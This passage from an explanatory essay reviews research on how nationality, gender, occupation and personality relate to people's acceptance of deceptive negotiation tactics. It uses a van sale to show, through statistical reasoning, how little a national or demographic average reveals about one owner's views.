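| 2 | Inappropriate information gathering (2.41) | Traditional competitive bargaining (2.87) |
| 3 | Misrepresentation (2.11) | Attacking an opponent's network (2.49) |
| 4 | False promises (1.96) | Misrepresentation (2.42) |
| 5 | Attacking an opponent's network (1.82) | False promises (2.40) |

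Canada's and China's rankings of the five categories of tactics agree on the order of seven of the ten possible pairs. In both countries, traditional competitive bargaining is considered more acceptable than misrepresentation and false promises, by a margin very unlikely to be due to chance. False promises rank near the bottom in Canada and last in China.

The ranks exaggerate the differences in order between the two countries. It is safer to treat information gathering and competitive bargaining as tied in China. Liu and colleagues emphasise that Chinese participants considered information gathering the most appropriate category, but it led by only 0.08, and with 170 participants the margin of error on that difference is about 0.12 either way. The bottom three Chinese averages are also too close together to rank with confidence. The countries do differ in how far apart the categories are.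 In Canada, competitive bargaining led information gathering by a clear 0.37, and the averages for the five categories covered a range of 0.96, compared with 0.55 in China.

The order of the tactics is less useful when their averages are closer together. Knowing that a tactic is a false promise rather than a misrepresentation should slightly lower the representative's estimate for a Canadian owner, but it should hardly change the estimate for a Chinese owner, because the Chinese averages for the two tactics differ by only 0.02.

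The categories may also not mean the same thing in different countries, since people elsewhere might not group the tactics as the American MBA students did. *Ethical decision making in negotiation* (Rivers, 2004) examined this with Chinese and Australian negotiators by testing the scale for metric equivalence, which requires each item to be related to its category equally strongly in both groups. Rivers concluded that researchers should not derive types of tactic from ratings of appropriateness, because the patterns in those ratings are likely to vary between groups of negotiators. She instead proposed a new list of types based on what the tactics are, such as different kinds of deception.

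Liu and colleagues' own figures may show the same problem. Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when ratings of the items in a category correlate more strongly, was 0.79 for misrepresentation in Canada but 0.61 in China. For attacks on the counterpart's network, it was 0.73 in Canada and 0.61 in China. Liu and colleagues regard these figures as evidence that the scale works in both countries, and the averages are still a fair summary of how people rated a fixed list of tactics. But Chinese participants' ratings of one kind of misrepresentation predicted their ratings of another less well than Canadian participants' ratings did.

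Among the deceptions that matter to the van's owner, people in both countries seem to accept familiar hard bargaining, including feigned patience, more readily than false statements or false promises. The order of the remaining categories in one country is not a reliable guide to their order in another. Even the evidence for the shared pattern consists mainly of detailed figures from two countries, the North American research behind the scale, and Xiao and Ma's broader finding about accepted strategies, so someone negotiating for an owner from Nigeria or Brazil would be extrapolating.

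### The nationality of the counterpart

The ratings so far don't take into account who the other negotiator is. Cambridge Judge Business School's *More or less ethical* (2015) describes an experiment in which Yu Yang, David De Cremer and Chao Wang tested whether the counterpart's nationality makes a difference. Their 389 American and 421 Chinese participants were all over 22, and the vast majority had jobs and at least some college education.

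Each participant imagined being the lead negotiator for a heavy equipment manufacturer, based in Illinois for the Americans and in Hunan for the Chinese. The company would make a loss unless it sold some expensive excavators. The counterpart was called either Justin Adams or Jia Liu, and was either nearby in the participant's own country or far away in the other one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to use each of 16 tactics from the five SINS categories. The averages were as follows.

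| | American counterpart | Chinese counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| American participants | 2.75 | 3.00 |
| Chinese participants | 3.92 | 4.06 |

The Americans were significantly more likely to use the tactics against a Chinese counterpart than against another American. The increase of 0.25 came particularly from false promises and inappropriate information gathering. The Chinese participants were less likely to use the tactics, particularly false promises and attacks on the counterpart's network, against an American than against another Chinese person, but this difference of 0.14 narrowly missed statistical significance.

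Americans facing a Chinese company were more likely to use such tactics than Americans facing other Americans, but their average of 3.00 was still well below both Chinese averages. The Trusted Professional, a publication for accountants in New York, wrongly reported that they became more likely to use them "than their Chinese counterparts".

The participant's own nationality made far more difference than the counterpart's. When both sides came from the same country, the Chinese average was 1.31 points higher than the American one. When the sides came from different countries, the gap was 0.92, about 30% smaller. The counterpart's nationality shifted the averages by 0.25 and 0.14 on a seven-point scale, so De Cremer's statement that it has "an immense impact", quoted by Cambridge Judge Business School (2016), seems too strong. If the van's owner is American and the buyer is Chinese, the representative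 has reason to raise the estimate for a false promise slightly, but not to move it from "no" to "yes".

The design also varied the counterpart's nationality and distance together. People might feel freer to mislead someone far away, whom they are unlikely to meet again. But distance alone can't explain the results, since it should have made the Chinese participants more willing to use the tactics against an American, and they were slightly less willing.

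The table can also be read as showing that both groups were more willing to use the tactics against a Chinese counterpart. De Cremer's explanation is that negotiators stereotype people from another culture and choose tactics that exploit the stereotype. Participants may also have expected Jia Liu to use hard tactics and prepared to do the same, much as the students in Volkema and colleagues' leasing exercise used more questionable tactics when their counterparts did. The averages can't distinguish between these motives.

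The Program on Negotiation's *International Negotiations and Cognitive Biases in Negotiation*, which draws on a review by Rivers, notes that experienced negotiators often hear stories about the unethical behaviour of other nationalities, and that ambiguous tactics can lead people to assume a counterpart has sinister motives. A representative who has picked up a stereotype of Chinese buyers from such stories could easily overestimate how much deception an American owner would want used against one.

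Elahee, Kirby and Nasif had already studied national culture, trust and perceptions of ethical behaviour in negotiations within and between the three NAFTA countries, Canada, Mexico and the United States, in a 2002 paper that preceded Yang and colleagues' experiment. The inclusion of trust raises the possibility that a counterpart's nationality matters partly because people trust foreigners more or less than they trust their compatriots.

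Finally, the size of the national gap depends on what researchers ask. Yang and colleagues asked how likely people were to use the tactics and found a 1.31-point gap between Americans and Chinese facing their compatriots, which is 22% of the range of a 1-to-7 scale. Liu and colleagues asked how appropriate the tactics were and found a 0.41-point gap between Canadians and Chinese, about 10% of the range of a 1-to-5 scale. The gaps may also differ because Americans differ from Canadians, or because a looming loss tempts some people more than others.

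In *A Comparison of Perceptions of Ethical Negotiation Behavior*, Volkema (1998) asked current and future business professionals in Mexico and the United States to rate the appropriateness and likely use of 17 tactics. His results suggest that the gap between the two ratings differs between the countries, so subtracting a fixed amount from the national difference in likely use doesn't give the national difference in approval. Liu and colleagues' smaller figures are more relevant to the van owner's representative, who cares mainly about approval.

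### Explanations for the differences

Researchers have offered several explanations for these patterns. Which one is right matters to a representative, because some imply that the national average applies only in certain situations.

If people feel they owe honesty mainly to those they have ties with, they should accept more deception of strangers than of friends. Rivers tested this in her 2004 thesis by comparing how Chinese and Australian negotiators rated the SINS tactics depending on how close they were to the other party. The Chinese negotiators were generally more accepting, but their ratings depended more on the relationship. Rivers's *Negotiating with the Chinese* reports a similar result from interviews and a survey. Chinese negotiators rated ambiguous tactics as significantly less appropriate when they had a relationship with the other side.

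This is good evidence that relationships affect what deception negotiators accept. The standard SINS instructions don't describe the counterpart. If the Chinese participants in other studies imagined a stranger, their national averages would overstate what they accept towards someone they know. An owner from Harbin may be no more willing than one from Toronto to deceive a buyer who has been a customer for twenty years.

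Chinese negotiators do not seem to treat all their compatriots as members of their own group. If they did, Yang and colleagues' participants should have used fewer questionable tactics against Jia Liu than against Justin Adams, but they tended to use slightly more. The loyalty that Rivers measured seems to be loyalty to people one has dealt with, rather than to compatriots in general.

Ma, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) compared Pakistan and India in *Ethically Questionable Negotiation Strategies in South Asia*. Participants in Pakistan considered questionable strategies more appropriate than participants in India did, which the researchers attribute to stronger tribalism, or group loyalty, in Pakistan. Collectivism, the tendency to put the group before the individual, was related to the ratings in Pakistan but not in India, so it can't be a universal reason for accepting deception. The evidence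 for tribalism is limited, because the two countries differ in many other ways and a comparison of two national averages can't separate its effect from theirs. The study is better evidence that neighbouring countries can differ, which means a base rate for "Asia" would be of little use.

People may also learn from their culture what kind of activity negotiation is. Rivers and Volkema point to the 36 Stratagems, a traditional Chinese collection of advice on outwitting an enemy. One stratagem is to make a noise in the east and attack in the west. The seller of the van might use it by arguing at length about the tyres to keep the buyer from thinking about the gearbox. Someone who grew up with such ideas might see diversion as a skill.

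Rivers and Volkema predicted that Chinese participants would be more accepting of tactics related to the stratagems, and found that they were more accepting of diverting attention, misrepresentation and false promises. This supports the theory, since the prediction could have failed. But other explanations also predict greater acceptance of misrepresentation and false promises, which Liu and colleagues found among Chinese participants too. Greater acceptance of diverting attention is more specific to this theory. A proper test would examine whether Chinese people who think of negotiation in terms of the stratagems accept these tactics more than those who don't.

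Face is a person's standing and dignity in the eyes of others, and Rivers and Volkema expected its importance to affect the ratings too. It could explain the results for feigned emotion, since pretended warmth protects the counterpart's dignity and pretended anger threatens it. It doesn't explain why the Chinese participants in Liu and colleagues' study were more accepting of attacks on the counterpart's network, since threatening to make someone look foolish in front of their boss directly attacks their face. Perhaps people who care a lot about face also see such a threat as a powerful tool. But if concern for face can explain both approval and disapproval of humiliating tactics, it isn't much help in predicting what a particular owner would allow.

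Deception may be more acceptable where courts and regulators do little to punish it, or where people can less easily afford to lose a sale. The broadest relevant study, Volkema's *Demographic, cultural, and economic predictors of perceived ethicality of negotiation behavior* (2004), covered nine countries. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, income per head and Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions, which score whole countries on values such as individualism, predicted the acceptability or likely use of at least one of the five categories of negotiation behavior.

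Comparing nine countries goes further than comparing two, but nine is still a small number. However many people take part, there are only nine values for national income and nine for individualism. With nine points, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be significant by the usual test. Five categories and two kinds of rating also give ten chances to find a significant correlation. Richer countries also tend to be more individualistic, so it is hard to tell whether income or culture is responsible.

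Rivers and Lytle, in *Lying, Cheating Foreigners!! Negotiation Ethics across Cultures*, propose a model that combines the two. In their model, culture shapes the law, company codes of ethics, company goals and how negotiators see the other party, as well as how people interpret all of these. This explains why national averages might depend on the setting, but the paper does not test the model.

*Negotiating Ethics in China* (Rivers, 2013) reports exploratory interviews in which neither Australian nor Chinese negotiators were concerned about Chinese laws, although they viewed corporate codes of ethics differently. If weak enforcement makes deception more acceptable, it should therefore also affect Australians working in China. Where a negotiator currently does business would then be as informative as their nationality. However, the interviews didn't measure how many deceptions anyone accepted.

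Xiao and Ma found that students from both Taiwan and mainland China were more accepting of deception than Canadian students, even though Taiwan's legal and political systems are very different from the mainland's. This favours an explanation based on something the two societies share, such as language or tradition, over one based on the quality of their institutions. The evidence is far from conclusive, since all three groups were business students and may have had little experience of courts or contracts.

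Loyalty to people one knows has the most direct support of these explanations, because Rivers varied the relationship and measured the effect on the ratings. For the others, the researchers mostly compared countries and then inferred a cause.

The causes of these differences can change over time. McColl, Descubes and Elahee (2017), in *How the Chinese really negotiate*, observed a real trade negotiation between Australians and Chinese, and argue that Chinese negotiators now handle conflict with a blend of traditional Chinese and Western styles. One negotiation can't establish a national trend, but it is a reason to be careful with averages from older studies. A 30-year-old business owner in Harbin today, for example, was still a child when people filled in the questionnaire for Rivers's 2004 thesis.

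## How much nationality reveals about one person

The gap between Yang and colleagues' American and Chinese participants is large by the standards of this research. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Are your negotiation tactics ethical?* (2016) introduces their experiment by asking whether one could judge from nationality alone how likely someone is to use questionable tactics. A representative who knows only that the van's owner is Chinese would have to do this. How often the representative would be right depends on both the gap between the two countries' averages and how much people within each country differ.

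### From two averages to one owner

With a counterpart from their own country, the Americans averaged 2.75 and the Chinese 4.06 on the scale from 1 to 7. Cambridge Judge Business School reports these averages without standard deviations, so the calculation below assumes that both groups' answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.2. That value seems realistic because similar questionnaires produced standard deviations of 1.29 for Mell and colleagues' participants with an agent and about 0.94 for Volkema and colleagues' students, after dividing the students' totals by the 18 items.

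If scores in each country follow a bell curve, about 15% of the Americans and about 52% of the Chinese participants score above 4, the midpoint of the scale. The midpoint is 1.25 points, or 1.04 standard deviations, above the American average and just below the Chinese average.

If we pick one person at random from each country, the Chinese person's score will be 1.31 points higher than the American's on average, with a standard deviation across pairs of 1.2 × √2 = 1.70. The Chinese person will therefore have the higher score about 78% of the time.

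If the groups are equally large, each national average lies 0.655 points from the overall average. The variance is then 0.655² = 0.43 between countries and 1.2² = 1.44 within them, so nationality accounts for 0.43 / (0.43 + 1.44), or about 23%, of the total variance.

Other assumptions about the standard deviation give different results.

| Assumed standard deviation | Americans above 4 | Chinese above 4 | Chinese person scores higher | Variance due to nationality |
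|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8% | 53% | 85% | 35% |
| 1.2 | 15% | 52% | 78% | 23% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 52% | 73% | 16% |

The share of Chinese participants above 4 hardly changes from row to row, because their average is so close to the midpoint. Whichever row is correct, a representative guessing which side of 4 a Chinese owner falls on would be right about half the time. With a standard deviation of 1.2, the same guess about an American owner would be right about 85% of the time.

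Nationality is somewhat informative in the Chinese case. In an equal mix of the two groups, 33% of people score above 4, and learning that the owner is Chinese raises the estimated chance that they do to 52%. Before learning this, the representative could fairly safely guess that the owner did not score above 4, but now either answer is about equally likely. Knowing the owner's nationality also reduces the typical error in predicting their exact score from 1.37 points to 1.20.

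The scores average 16 very different tactics and measure likely use, not approval. The 52% is therefore also not the chance that a Chinese owner would use any particular deception or agree to the representative using it.

Applied to Liu and colleagues' Canadian and Chinese ratings of approval, the same calculation gives the following results.

| Category | A random Chinese participant is more accepting than a random Canadian | Variance due to nationality |
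|---|---|---|
| Traditional competitive bargaining | 53% | less than 1% |
| Inappropriate information gathering | 64% | 6% |
| Misrepresentation | 61% | 4% |
| False promises | 63% | 6% |
| Attacking an opponent's network | 72% | 14% |

These percentages are approximate, because the answers can't follow a bell curve exactly when many people choose the lowest rating. For misrepresentation and false promises, the two categories that matter most to the van's buyer, about two comparisons in five would go against the national pattern, with the Canadian more accepting.

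### Overlap between countries

A difference between two groups can be highly statistically significant even when most of their answers overlap. Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, illustrate this with trust in science among 2,202 Americans and 911 Yemenis. The Yemenis trusted science more, by about half a standard deviation, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in 10,000. Yet the two sets of answers overlapped by 80%. Even a gap of 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call large, leaves an overlap of 69%. The gap in the US–China example is about 1.1 standard deviations, which leaves an overlap of about 59%.

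Hanel and colleagues compared groups of people on 22 variables, including values, moral attitudes and trust, using survey answers from 86,272 people in 60 countries. They grouped people by country, gender, age, income, education and religion, and the average overlap between two groups was more than 90%. According to Science Trends' *People from different countries age groups and with different formal education level*, countries overlapped least, though still a great deal. Nationality therefore seems to be one of the more informative facts about a person on these questions, though still not very informative.

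Nationality matters most to a representative's decision when two national averages fall on opposite sides of the line between allowing a tactic and forbidding it. Low overlap between two groups doesn't necessarily mean that their averages do. In Hanel and colleagues' data, Indians and Libyans overlapped by only 42% on trust in science, yet both groups were clearly on the trusting side of the scale. Similarly, the best guess for either a Canadian or a Chinese owner is that they would object to false promises.

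### Variation within countries

Comparing two countries chosen for their contrast may exaggerate how much nationality matters. In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) combined 558 studies of the four values Hofstede used to compare cultures: acceptance of unequal power, individualism, competitiveness (which he called masculinity) and unease with uncertainty. Only 16–21% of the variance in these values was between countries, and the rest was within them.

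For the van's owner, even 16–21% is probably too high. Each data point in the analysis was the average of a sample, such as a group of students or managers, and averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. When each person is a separate data point, country explains much less. Taras and colleagues cite Hofstede's own figure of 4.2% and a reanalysis of his data by Gerhart and Fang that found 1–7%. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) gives 2–4% for the same reanalysis and adds an estimate of 1.2% from a review of research on individualism and collectivism. If country explains 4.2% of the variance, knowing someone's country reduces the typical error in predicting their answer by only about 2%.

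These figures are low partly because they come from single survey questions, which people answer inconsistently. Averaging several questions reduces that noise, so country explains a larger share of the variation. The figures also concern general values, not deception. Saucier, Kenner and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-cultural differences in a global "survey of world views"*, surveyed 8,883 people in 33 countries, almost all of them students. They found moderate differences between countries in Machiavellianism, the readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends, while values were not among the topics that differed most. Country may therefore explain more about deception than about values in general. However, the shares calculated from Liu and colleagues' figures are still small, at 4% for misrepresentation and 6% for false promises.

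Taras and colleagues argue that other groupings often describe cultures better than countries do. For example, occupation accounted for about half of the variance between samples in acceptance of unequal power. They suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work-related values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a builder a few blocks away. Quartz's *Why you shouldn't identify your colleagues with their home country* quotes Taras as saying that he could predict a person's cultural values fairly accurately from their income. The evidence doesn't support such confidence about individuals, because it comes from sample averages, and even there no grouping explained more than about half of the variance. A representative who knew an owner's income instead of their nationality would still be guessing at the owner's values.

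### Do the ratings mean the same thing in both countries?

The calculations so far assume that a 3 from a Chinese participant expresses the same opinion as a 3 from a Canadian. This is the question of measurement equivalence: whether people with the same attitude give the same ratings regardless of which group they belong to. The earlier model of a rating needs one more term to show the problem:

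rating = starting level + loading × factor + remainder

The factor is still the person's leniency towards a kind of tactic. An item's starting level is the rating that someone with a standard degree of leniency would give it. If the starting level is higher in one country than in another, the first country's average rating will be higher even when people in both are equally lenient.

Researchers usually test equivalence in stages. They check whether the same items group together in each country, then whether the loadings are equal (the metric equivalence that Rivers examined), and then whether the starting levels are equal. The data must pass the third check before researchers can safely interpret a difference between two averages as a difference in attitude.

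The starting levels might differ partly because of translation. Saucier and colleagues checked their translations by back-translation, in which a translator puts the foreign version back into the original language for comparison with the original. This catches many errors but not differences in what an accurate translation brings to mind. People in Toronto and Harbin might read the SINS item about expensive gifts differently even if it were translated perfectly.

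The information-gathering category has three items, and the Chinese average was 0.54 points higher than the Canadian one. For the item about gifts to produce the whole difference alone, its starting level would have to be 1.62 points higher in China, on a scale that spans only four points. A different reading of this item could easily account for part of the gap, but the effect would have to be extreme to account for all of it.

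The way people answer questionnaires can also affect the ratings. Some people tend to agree with any statement, some prefer the ends of a scale, and others stay near the middle. If people in one country tended to give higher numbers, that country would look more accepting of every tactic. This can't be the main explanation for Liu and colleagues' results, because the Chinese and Canadian averages for traditional competitive bargaining were almost the same. Yang and colleagues' total score is more vulnerable to this bias, which would raise all 16 ratings.

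People may also imagine different counterparts. If participants in one country tended to picture a stranger and those in another a regular customer, the averages would differ, given the effect of relationships that Rivers found.

The same problems can hide a real difference. If two people both rate an extreme opening demand at 5, but one is thinking of asking $11,000 for a van worth $10,000 and the other is thinking of asking $20,000, the second is far more tolerant. So Canadians and Chinese may agree less about competitive bargaining than their ratings suggest.

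Some other questionnaires have proved equivalent across cultures, but not all have. *Measure invariance of the Political Skill Inventory (PSI) across five cultures* (2012) tested a measure of skill at influencing people at work on 1,511 employees in China, Germany, Russia, Turkey and the United States, and the measure passed a series of increasingly strict tests of equivalence. Yao, Ramirez-Marin and colleagues also established equivalence for a measure of cultural norms about dignity, face and honour, which they developed partly to explain differences in negotiation. Guo and Schneider gave 263 American and 537 Chinese students a questionnaire on how people overcome obstacles to outdoor recreation, but the English and Chinese versions did not appear to measure the same concept.

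The case for the SINS scale is incomplete. Rivers doubts whether the categories carry over between groups, and studies outside the United States have used different groupings. Banai, Stefanidis and colleagues (2014), in *Attitudes Toward Ethically Questionable Negotiation Tactics*, note that research in the United States identified five kinds of tactic. But Stefanidis, Banai and Richter, in *Employee attitudes toward questionable negotiation tactics*, found support for three (pretending, deceiving and lying) among 233 employees in Lima, and Goelzner, Stefanidis and Banai (2019), in *Ethically questionable negotiation tactics in the Austrian workplace*, validated three groups in Austria.

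The same three groups appeared in Peru and Austria, which is encouraging but mainly addresses the first stage of testing. It doesn't show that a score of 3 means the same thing in Lima as in Vienna. Until researchers establish equal starting levels in the countries being compared, a representative should treat national differences on the SINS scale as rough estimates, especially differences of a third of a point or less.

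### When countries and individuals show opposite patterns

Even if people in collectivist countries deceive more in negotiations, a representative can't infer that an owner with collectivist values would allow more deception. That inference is an example of the ecological fallacy, the error of assuming that a relation between group averages also holds among individuals.

Patterns across cultures can be reversed among individuals, so using them to judge one person can be badly misleading. In *Culture and Deception in Business Negotiations* (Triandis and colleagues, 2001), 1,583 participants from eight cultures responded to a scenario about an international negotiation. Participants from the more collectivist cultures reported using more deception, but individuals who were higher in allocentrism, the personal equivalent of collectivism, reported using less.

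Both results can be true at once, as an invented example with three people from each of two countries shows.

| | Group-mindedness | Willingness to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Country A, first person | 2 | 4 |
| Country A, second person | 3 | 3 |
| Country A, third person | 4 | 2 |
| Country B, first person | 4 | 6 |
| Country B, second person | 5 | 5 |
| Country B, third person | 6 | 4 |

Country B has the higher average for both group-mindedness and willingness to deceive (5 against 3 on each), but within each country, people who score one point higher on group-mindedness score one point lower on willingness to deceive. So something other than personal group-mindedness makes people in Country B more willing to deceive. It might be weaker courts, or what they think other negotiators will do.

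Suppose the van's owner comes from Country B and is devoted to her family and staff. She would probably be less willing to deceive than the typical person from Country B, though perhaps more willing than the typical person from Country A. A representative who applied the national pattern to her and concluded that she was especially willing to deceive would probably be wrong. It is safer to start from the national average and adjust it using what is known about differences between individuals in that country. This adjustment assumes that the individual pattern holds there, which it may not. In Ma and colleagues' study of South Asia, collectivism was related to the ratings in Pakistan but not in India.

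The results on lying and bribing deserve some caution. Eight cultures provide only eight national-level data points, one fewer than Volkema's nine-country study. The researchers also defined deception as a propensity to lie and bribe. A bribe doesn't necessarily mislead anyone, so the pattern for inventing a rival bid could differ.

People from the collectivist cultures in the study also reported more guilt, shame and disgust after deceiving someone, so frequent deception is not good evidence that people are comfortable with it. An owner who has often bluffed and felt bad about it may not want a representative to bluff on their behalf, or may be relieved to have someone else do it.

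### Owners with more than one culture

Nationality becomes even less informative when someone lives outside the country they come from. In *Ethically questionable negotiation tactics*, Stefanidis, Banai and colleagues (2021) surveyed Turks in Turkey and Germany, and Greeks in Greece and Cyprus, so they could consider nationality, country of residence and personal values separately.

Turks in Turkey and Germany, taken together, endorsed pretending more than Greeks in Greece and Cyprus did. But people of the same nationality also differed depending on where they lived. Turks in Germany accepted lying more than Turks in Turkey did, and accepted pretending less. Greeks in Greece accepted both deceiving and lying more than Greeks in Cyprus did.

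Stefanidis and colleagues distinguished individuals with vertical values, who accept hierarchy and inequality, from those with horizontal values, who see others as equals. Among both individualists and collectivists, participants with vertical values endorsed questionable tactics significantly more. Asking whether the owner is a collectivist may therefore be less informative than asking whether the owner accepts hierarchy.

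The effect of living abroad is less clear. Stefanidis and colleagues inferred national and societal values from people's nationality and place of residence, so these comparisons show that the groups differed but not which values were responsible. Turks who live in Germany may also differ from those in Turkey in education, occupation or family history, so the difference between the two groups doesn't show that moving to Germany changes anyone's view of lying.

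The results do count against assuming that such an owner's views fall between those typical of their two countries on every tactic. The Turks in Germany were more accepting of one kind of tactic than those in Turkey, and less accepting of another. The study had no comparable sample of Germans, so it can't show whether the Turks in Germany had moved towards local opinion on either kind.

If an owner grew up in Harbin and has run a business in Toronto for twenty years, the representative would have to choose between the Chinese and Canadian averages as a starting estimate. For false promises, Liu and colleagues' averages for the two countries differ by 0.44 points, while individuals in either country typically differ from their own national average by about 0.9 points. The representative would therefore gain more from learning how this owner differs from other people than from deciding which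 national average to use.

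## What personality, background and circumstances reveal

The owner's gender, trade and character might explain some of the differences between people from the same country. Researchers usually report such links as correlations, which can seem more useful than they are. Suppose a trait correlates at 0.3 with acceptance of deception, a respectable figure in personality research. If both follow a bell curve, people who are one standard deviation above average on the trait will average 0.3 standard deviations above the mean in acceptance. But individuals will vary around that value with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²) = 0.95. An owner with that trait score therefore has about a 62% chance of being more accepting than average, compared with 50% for an owner picked at random.

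| Correlation between trait and acceptance | Chance that someone one standard deviation above average on the trait is more accepting than average | Reduction in the typical error of a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 62% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 13% |

The middle column describes people in whom the trait is fairly pronounced, since only about one person in six is a full standard deviation above average. The trait is even less informative for people closer to average.

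An owner can also be more accepting than average and still object. Liu and colleagues' Canadian participants rated false promises 1.96 on average on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.91. If a trait correlates with these ratings at 0.3, a trait score one standard deviation above average would raise the expected rating only to 2.23, which is still clearly on the "inappropriate" side. A trait is more useful for predicting which side of the scale someone will choose when opinion is divided. The students in Volkema and colleagues' leasing exercise rated misrepresentation 3.85 out of 7 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.15, so the same trait score would raise the expected rating to 4.5, above the midpoint.

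### Gender, age, experience and occupation

Gender is the personal attribute with the most evidence. Nohe, Hüffmeier and colleagues (2022), in *Unethical choice in negotiations*, pooled 116 results from 70 samples, with 14,028 participants. Men were 0.25 standard deviations more inclined than women towards unethical tactics, and the true average difference probably lies between 0.19 and 0.31. The gap was 0.29 for how people judged the tactics, 0.21 for what they intended to do and 0.17 for what they did. These three figures are too close to show that the gap depends on the measure.

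The figure for judgements is the most relevant to a representative who wants to know what the owner approves of. With a gap of 0.29, a randomly chosen man will be more accepting of deception than a randomly chosen woman about 58% of the time. Gender accounts for about 2% of the variance in these judgements. If the representative knows only the owner's gender, the chance that the owner is more accepting than average is about 56% for a man and 44% for a woman.

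Nohe and colleagues write that the overall gap of 0.25 means men make unethical choices approximately one and a half times more often than women. This seems to confuse frequencies with odds. By the usual conversion, 0.25 standard deviations corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.6. If 40% of women deceived their counterpart in a given situation, that ratio would imply that about 51% of men did, which is only 1.3 times as many.

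The gap also varied between studies, from −0.28, with women less ethical than men, to 0.81. Some of this variation is chance, but the meta-analysis suggests the true gap in a new setting could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. The average gap was 0.34 among undergraduates and 0.17 among employees, a difference that just missed statistical significance. If the difference is real, research on undergraduates exaggerates how much a business owner's gender reveals. The gap was also smaller for strategic displays of positive emotion (0.12, based on only six results) than for other tactics (0.26).

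The gap was also 0.20 larger in studies whose instructions mentioned that participants might use unethical tactics. Nohe and colleagues had expected this cue to reduce the gap. They suggest that it makes a negotiation seem more competitive, and that some men then worry about their status if they don't act tough. A male owner who hears "would you like me to bluff?" might feel a similar pressure and give a bolder answer than he would to a neutral question, though these studies didn't test people instructing a representative.

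The gap shrank by 0.18 when people negotiated for somebody else. Nohe and colleagues explain this with role congruity theory, according to which people disapprove of those who break the expectations attached to their gender. Many people expect women to look after others, so a woman who deceives for a client breaks that expectation less than one who deceives for herself. The result suggests that a female broker may use tactics for clients that she would avoid when selling her own van, but it doesn't show which tactics a woman who owns a van would want her broker to use.

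Researchers disagree about how much the gender gap matters. The Program on Negotiation's *Deceptive Tactics in Negotiation* warns against reading too much into it, because other factors appear to be more influential. Kennedy and Kray (2022) argue that gender differences in dishonesty might matter more than the effect sizes suggest, since blatant lies and financial misreporting can seriously harm other people. Both positions are reasonable, because a small average difference can have large effects over thousands of negotiations but does little to help the representative predict how one owner will behave.

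The evidence on age is thinner. Earlier research often found older people stricter about questionable tactics, but the effect is probably modest. In Hanel and colleagues' data on values and attitudes, two groups typically overlapped by more than 90%. The overall gap between men and women, about a quarter of a standard deviation, also leaves an overlap of about 90%. Negotiating experience doesn't predict acceptance of deception any better. Mell and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16, which means that someone one standard deviation more experienced than average has a 56% chance of being more accepting of deception than average.

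Stereotypes about occupation, such as that salespeople are more devious than programmers, can mislead a representative. *Self-reported Inappropriate Negotiation Strategies Questionnaire Comparisons Among Business Versus Software Engineering Students* (2022) reports that business undergraduates at an American university were less willing to use the SINS tactics than software engineering undergraduates in the same college. The difference appeared whether the students had first read a long ethics case, a short one or none. But gender could account for part of the difference if there were more men among the engineers, and students may not resemble people who have worked in the trade for twenty years.

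People in the same occupation can also disagree sharply. *The ethical profile of global marketing negotiators* surveyed 995 marketing executives in six countries and sorted them into two types, "principled" and "corrupt". The "corrupt" executives judged unethical tactics more favourably. They were also more Machiavellian, more opportunistic and more relativist, meaning more doubtful that any moral rule holds everywhere. The two types came from cluster analysis, which groups people with similar scores and will find groups even where people vary smoothly between extremes. So there may not be two distinct kinds of marketing executive, and people near the boundary are probably more alike than the labels suggest. Still, a representative who knows only that the owner works in marketing doesn't know which end of this range the owner is nearer to.

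### Personality

People high in the personality trait Honesty-Humility are sincere and fair and have little wish to exploit others. Earlier research had linked the trait to less cheating in experiments, but estimates of the link's strength were imprecise, so Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, reanalysed 16 studies. In a common experiment, participants roll a die in private and earn more money the higher the number they report. Nobody on the other side expects them to bluff. An owner who would never lie about a die might still regard "I won't go below $10,500" as part of the game. The trait therefore probably predicts whether an owner would deny the gearbox fault better than it predicts whether they would overstate the lowest price they would accept.

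*Ethical and unethical negotiation tactic usage* examined Machiavellianism, narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance) and psychopathy (a callous disregard for others). In two studies, people who scored highly on these traits were more likely to choose unethical tactics. According to the same paper, however, research on personality in negotiation has had limited success, and its "fickle results" have led many researchers to doubt whether traits explain much.

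Part of any link between Machiavellianism and deceptive tactics is almost true by definition, because Machiavellianism questionnaires typically include direct questions about honesty and manipulation. People who say it is sensible to manipulate others will tend to approve of manipulating a counterpart, so their score adds little to what they would say if asked about the tactic itself.

Sujit Sekhar and Nishant Uppal combined such traits into a single "dark core", a tendency to pursue one's own aims at others' expense and find justifications for doing so. Dolan (2025), in *People with dark personalities more likely to use unethical tactics in negotiations*, reports that they surveyed 283 managers in India and that those with higher scores were more likely to say they used all five SINS categories of tactics. In Cohen's results, by contrast, empathy and guilt were associated with disapproval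 of different tactics. A high dark-core score might therefore justify raising the estimate for every tactic, while signs that an owner feels guilt easily would mainly lower the estimate for false promises.

Managers who valued their relationships were less likely to act on these tendencies. Dolan calls this a mediating role, which would normally mean that the dark core affects the use of tactics partly by making people care less about relationships. But he describes concern for relationships as weakening the link between the dark core and the use of tactics, which fits what statisticians call moderation. If it is moderation, a ruthless owner who depends on repeat customers may be stricter than a personality score suggests. Knowing about the relationship would add less to the prediction under mediation, because the score already reflects much of the owner's indifference to other people.

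Moral identity, or how important being moral is to a person's self-image, may help explain why women judge deceptive tactics more harshly than men. Nohe and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which women had a stronger moral identity than men. If moral identity is part of the reason, a representative who uses gender to predict the owner's view is partly using a poor substitute for moral identity.

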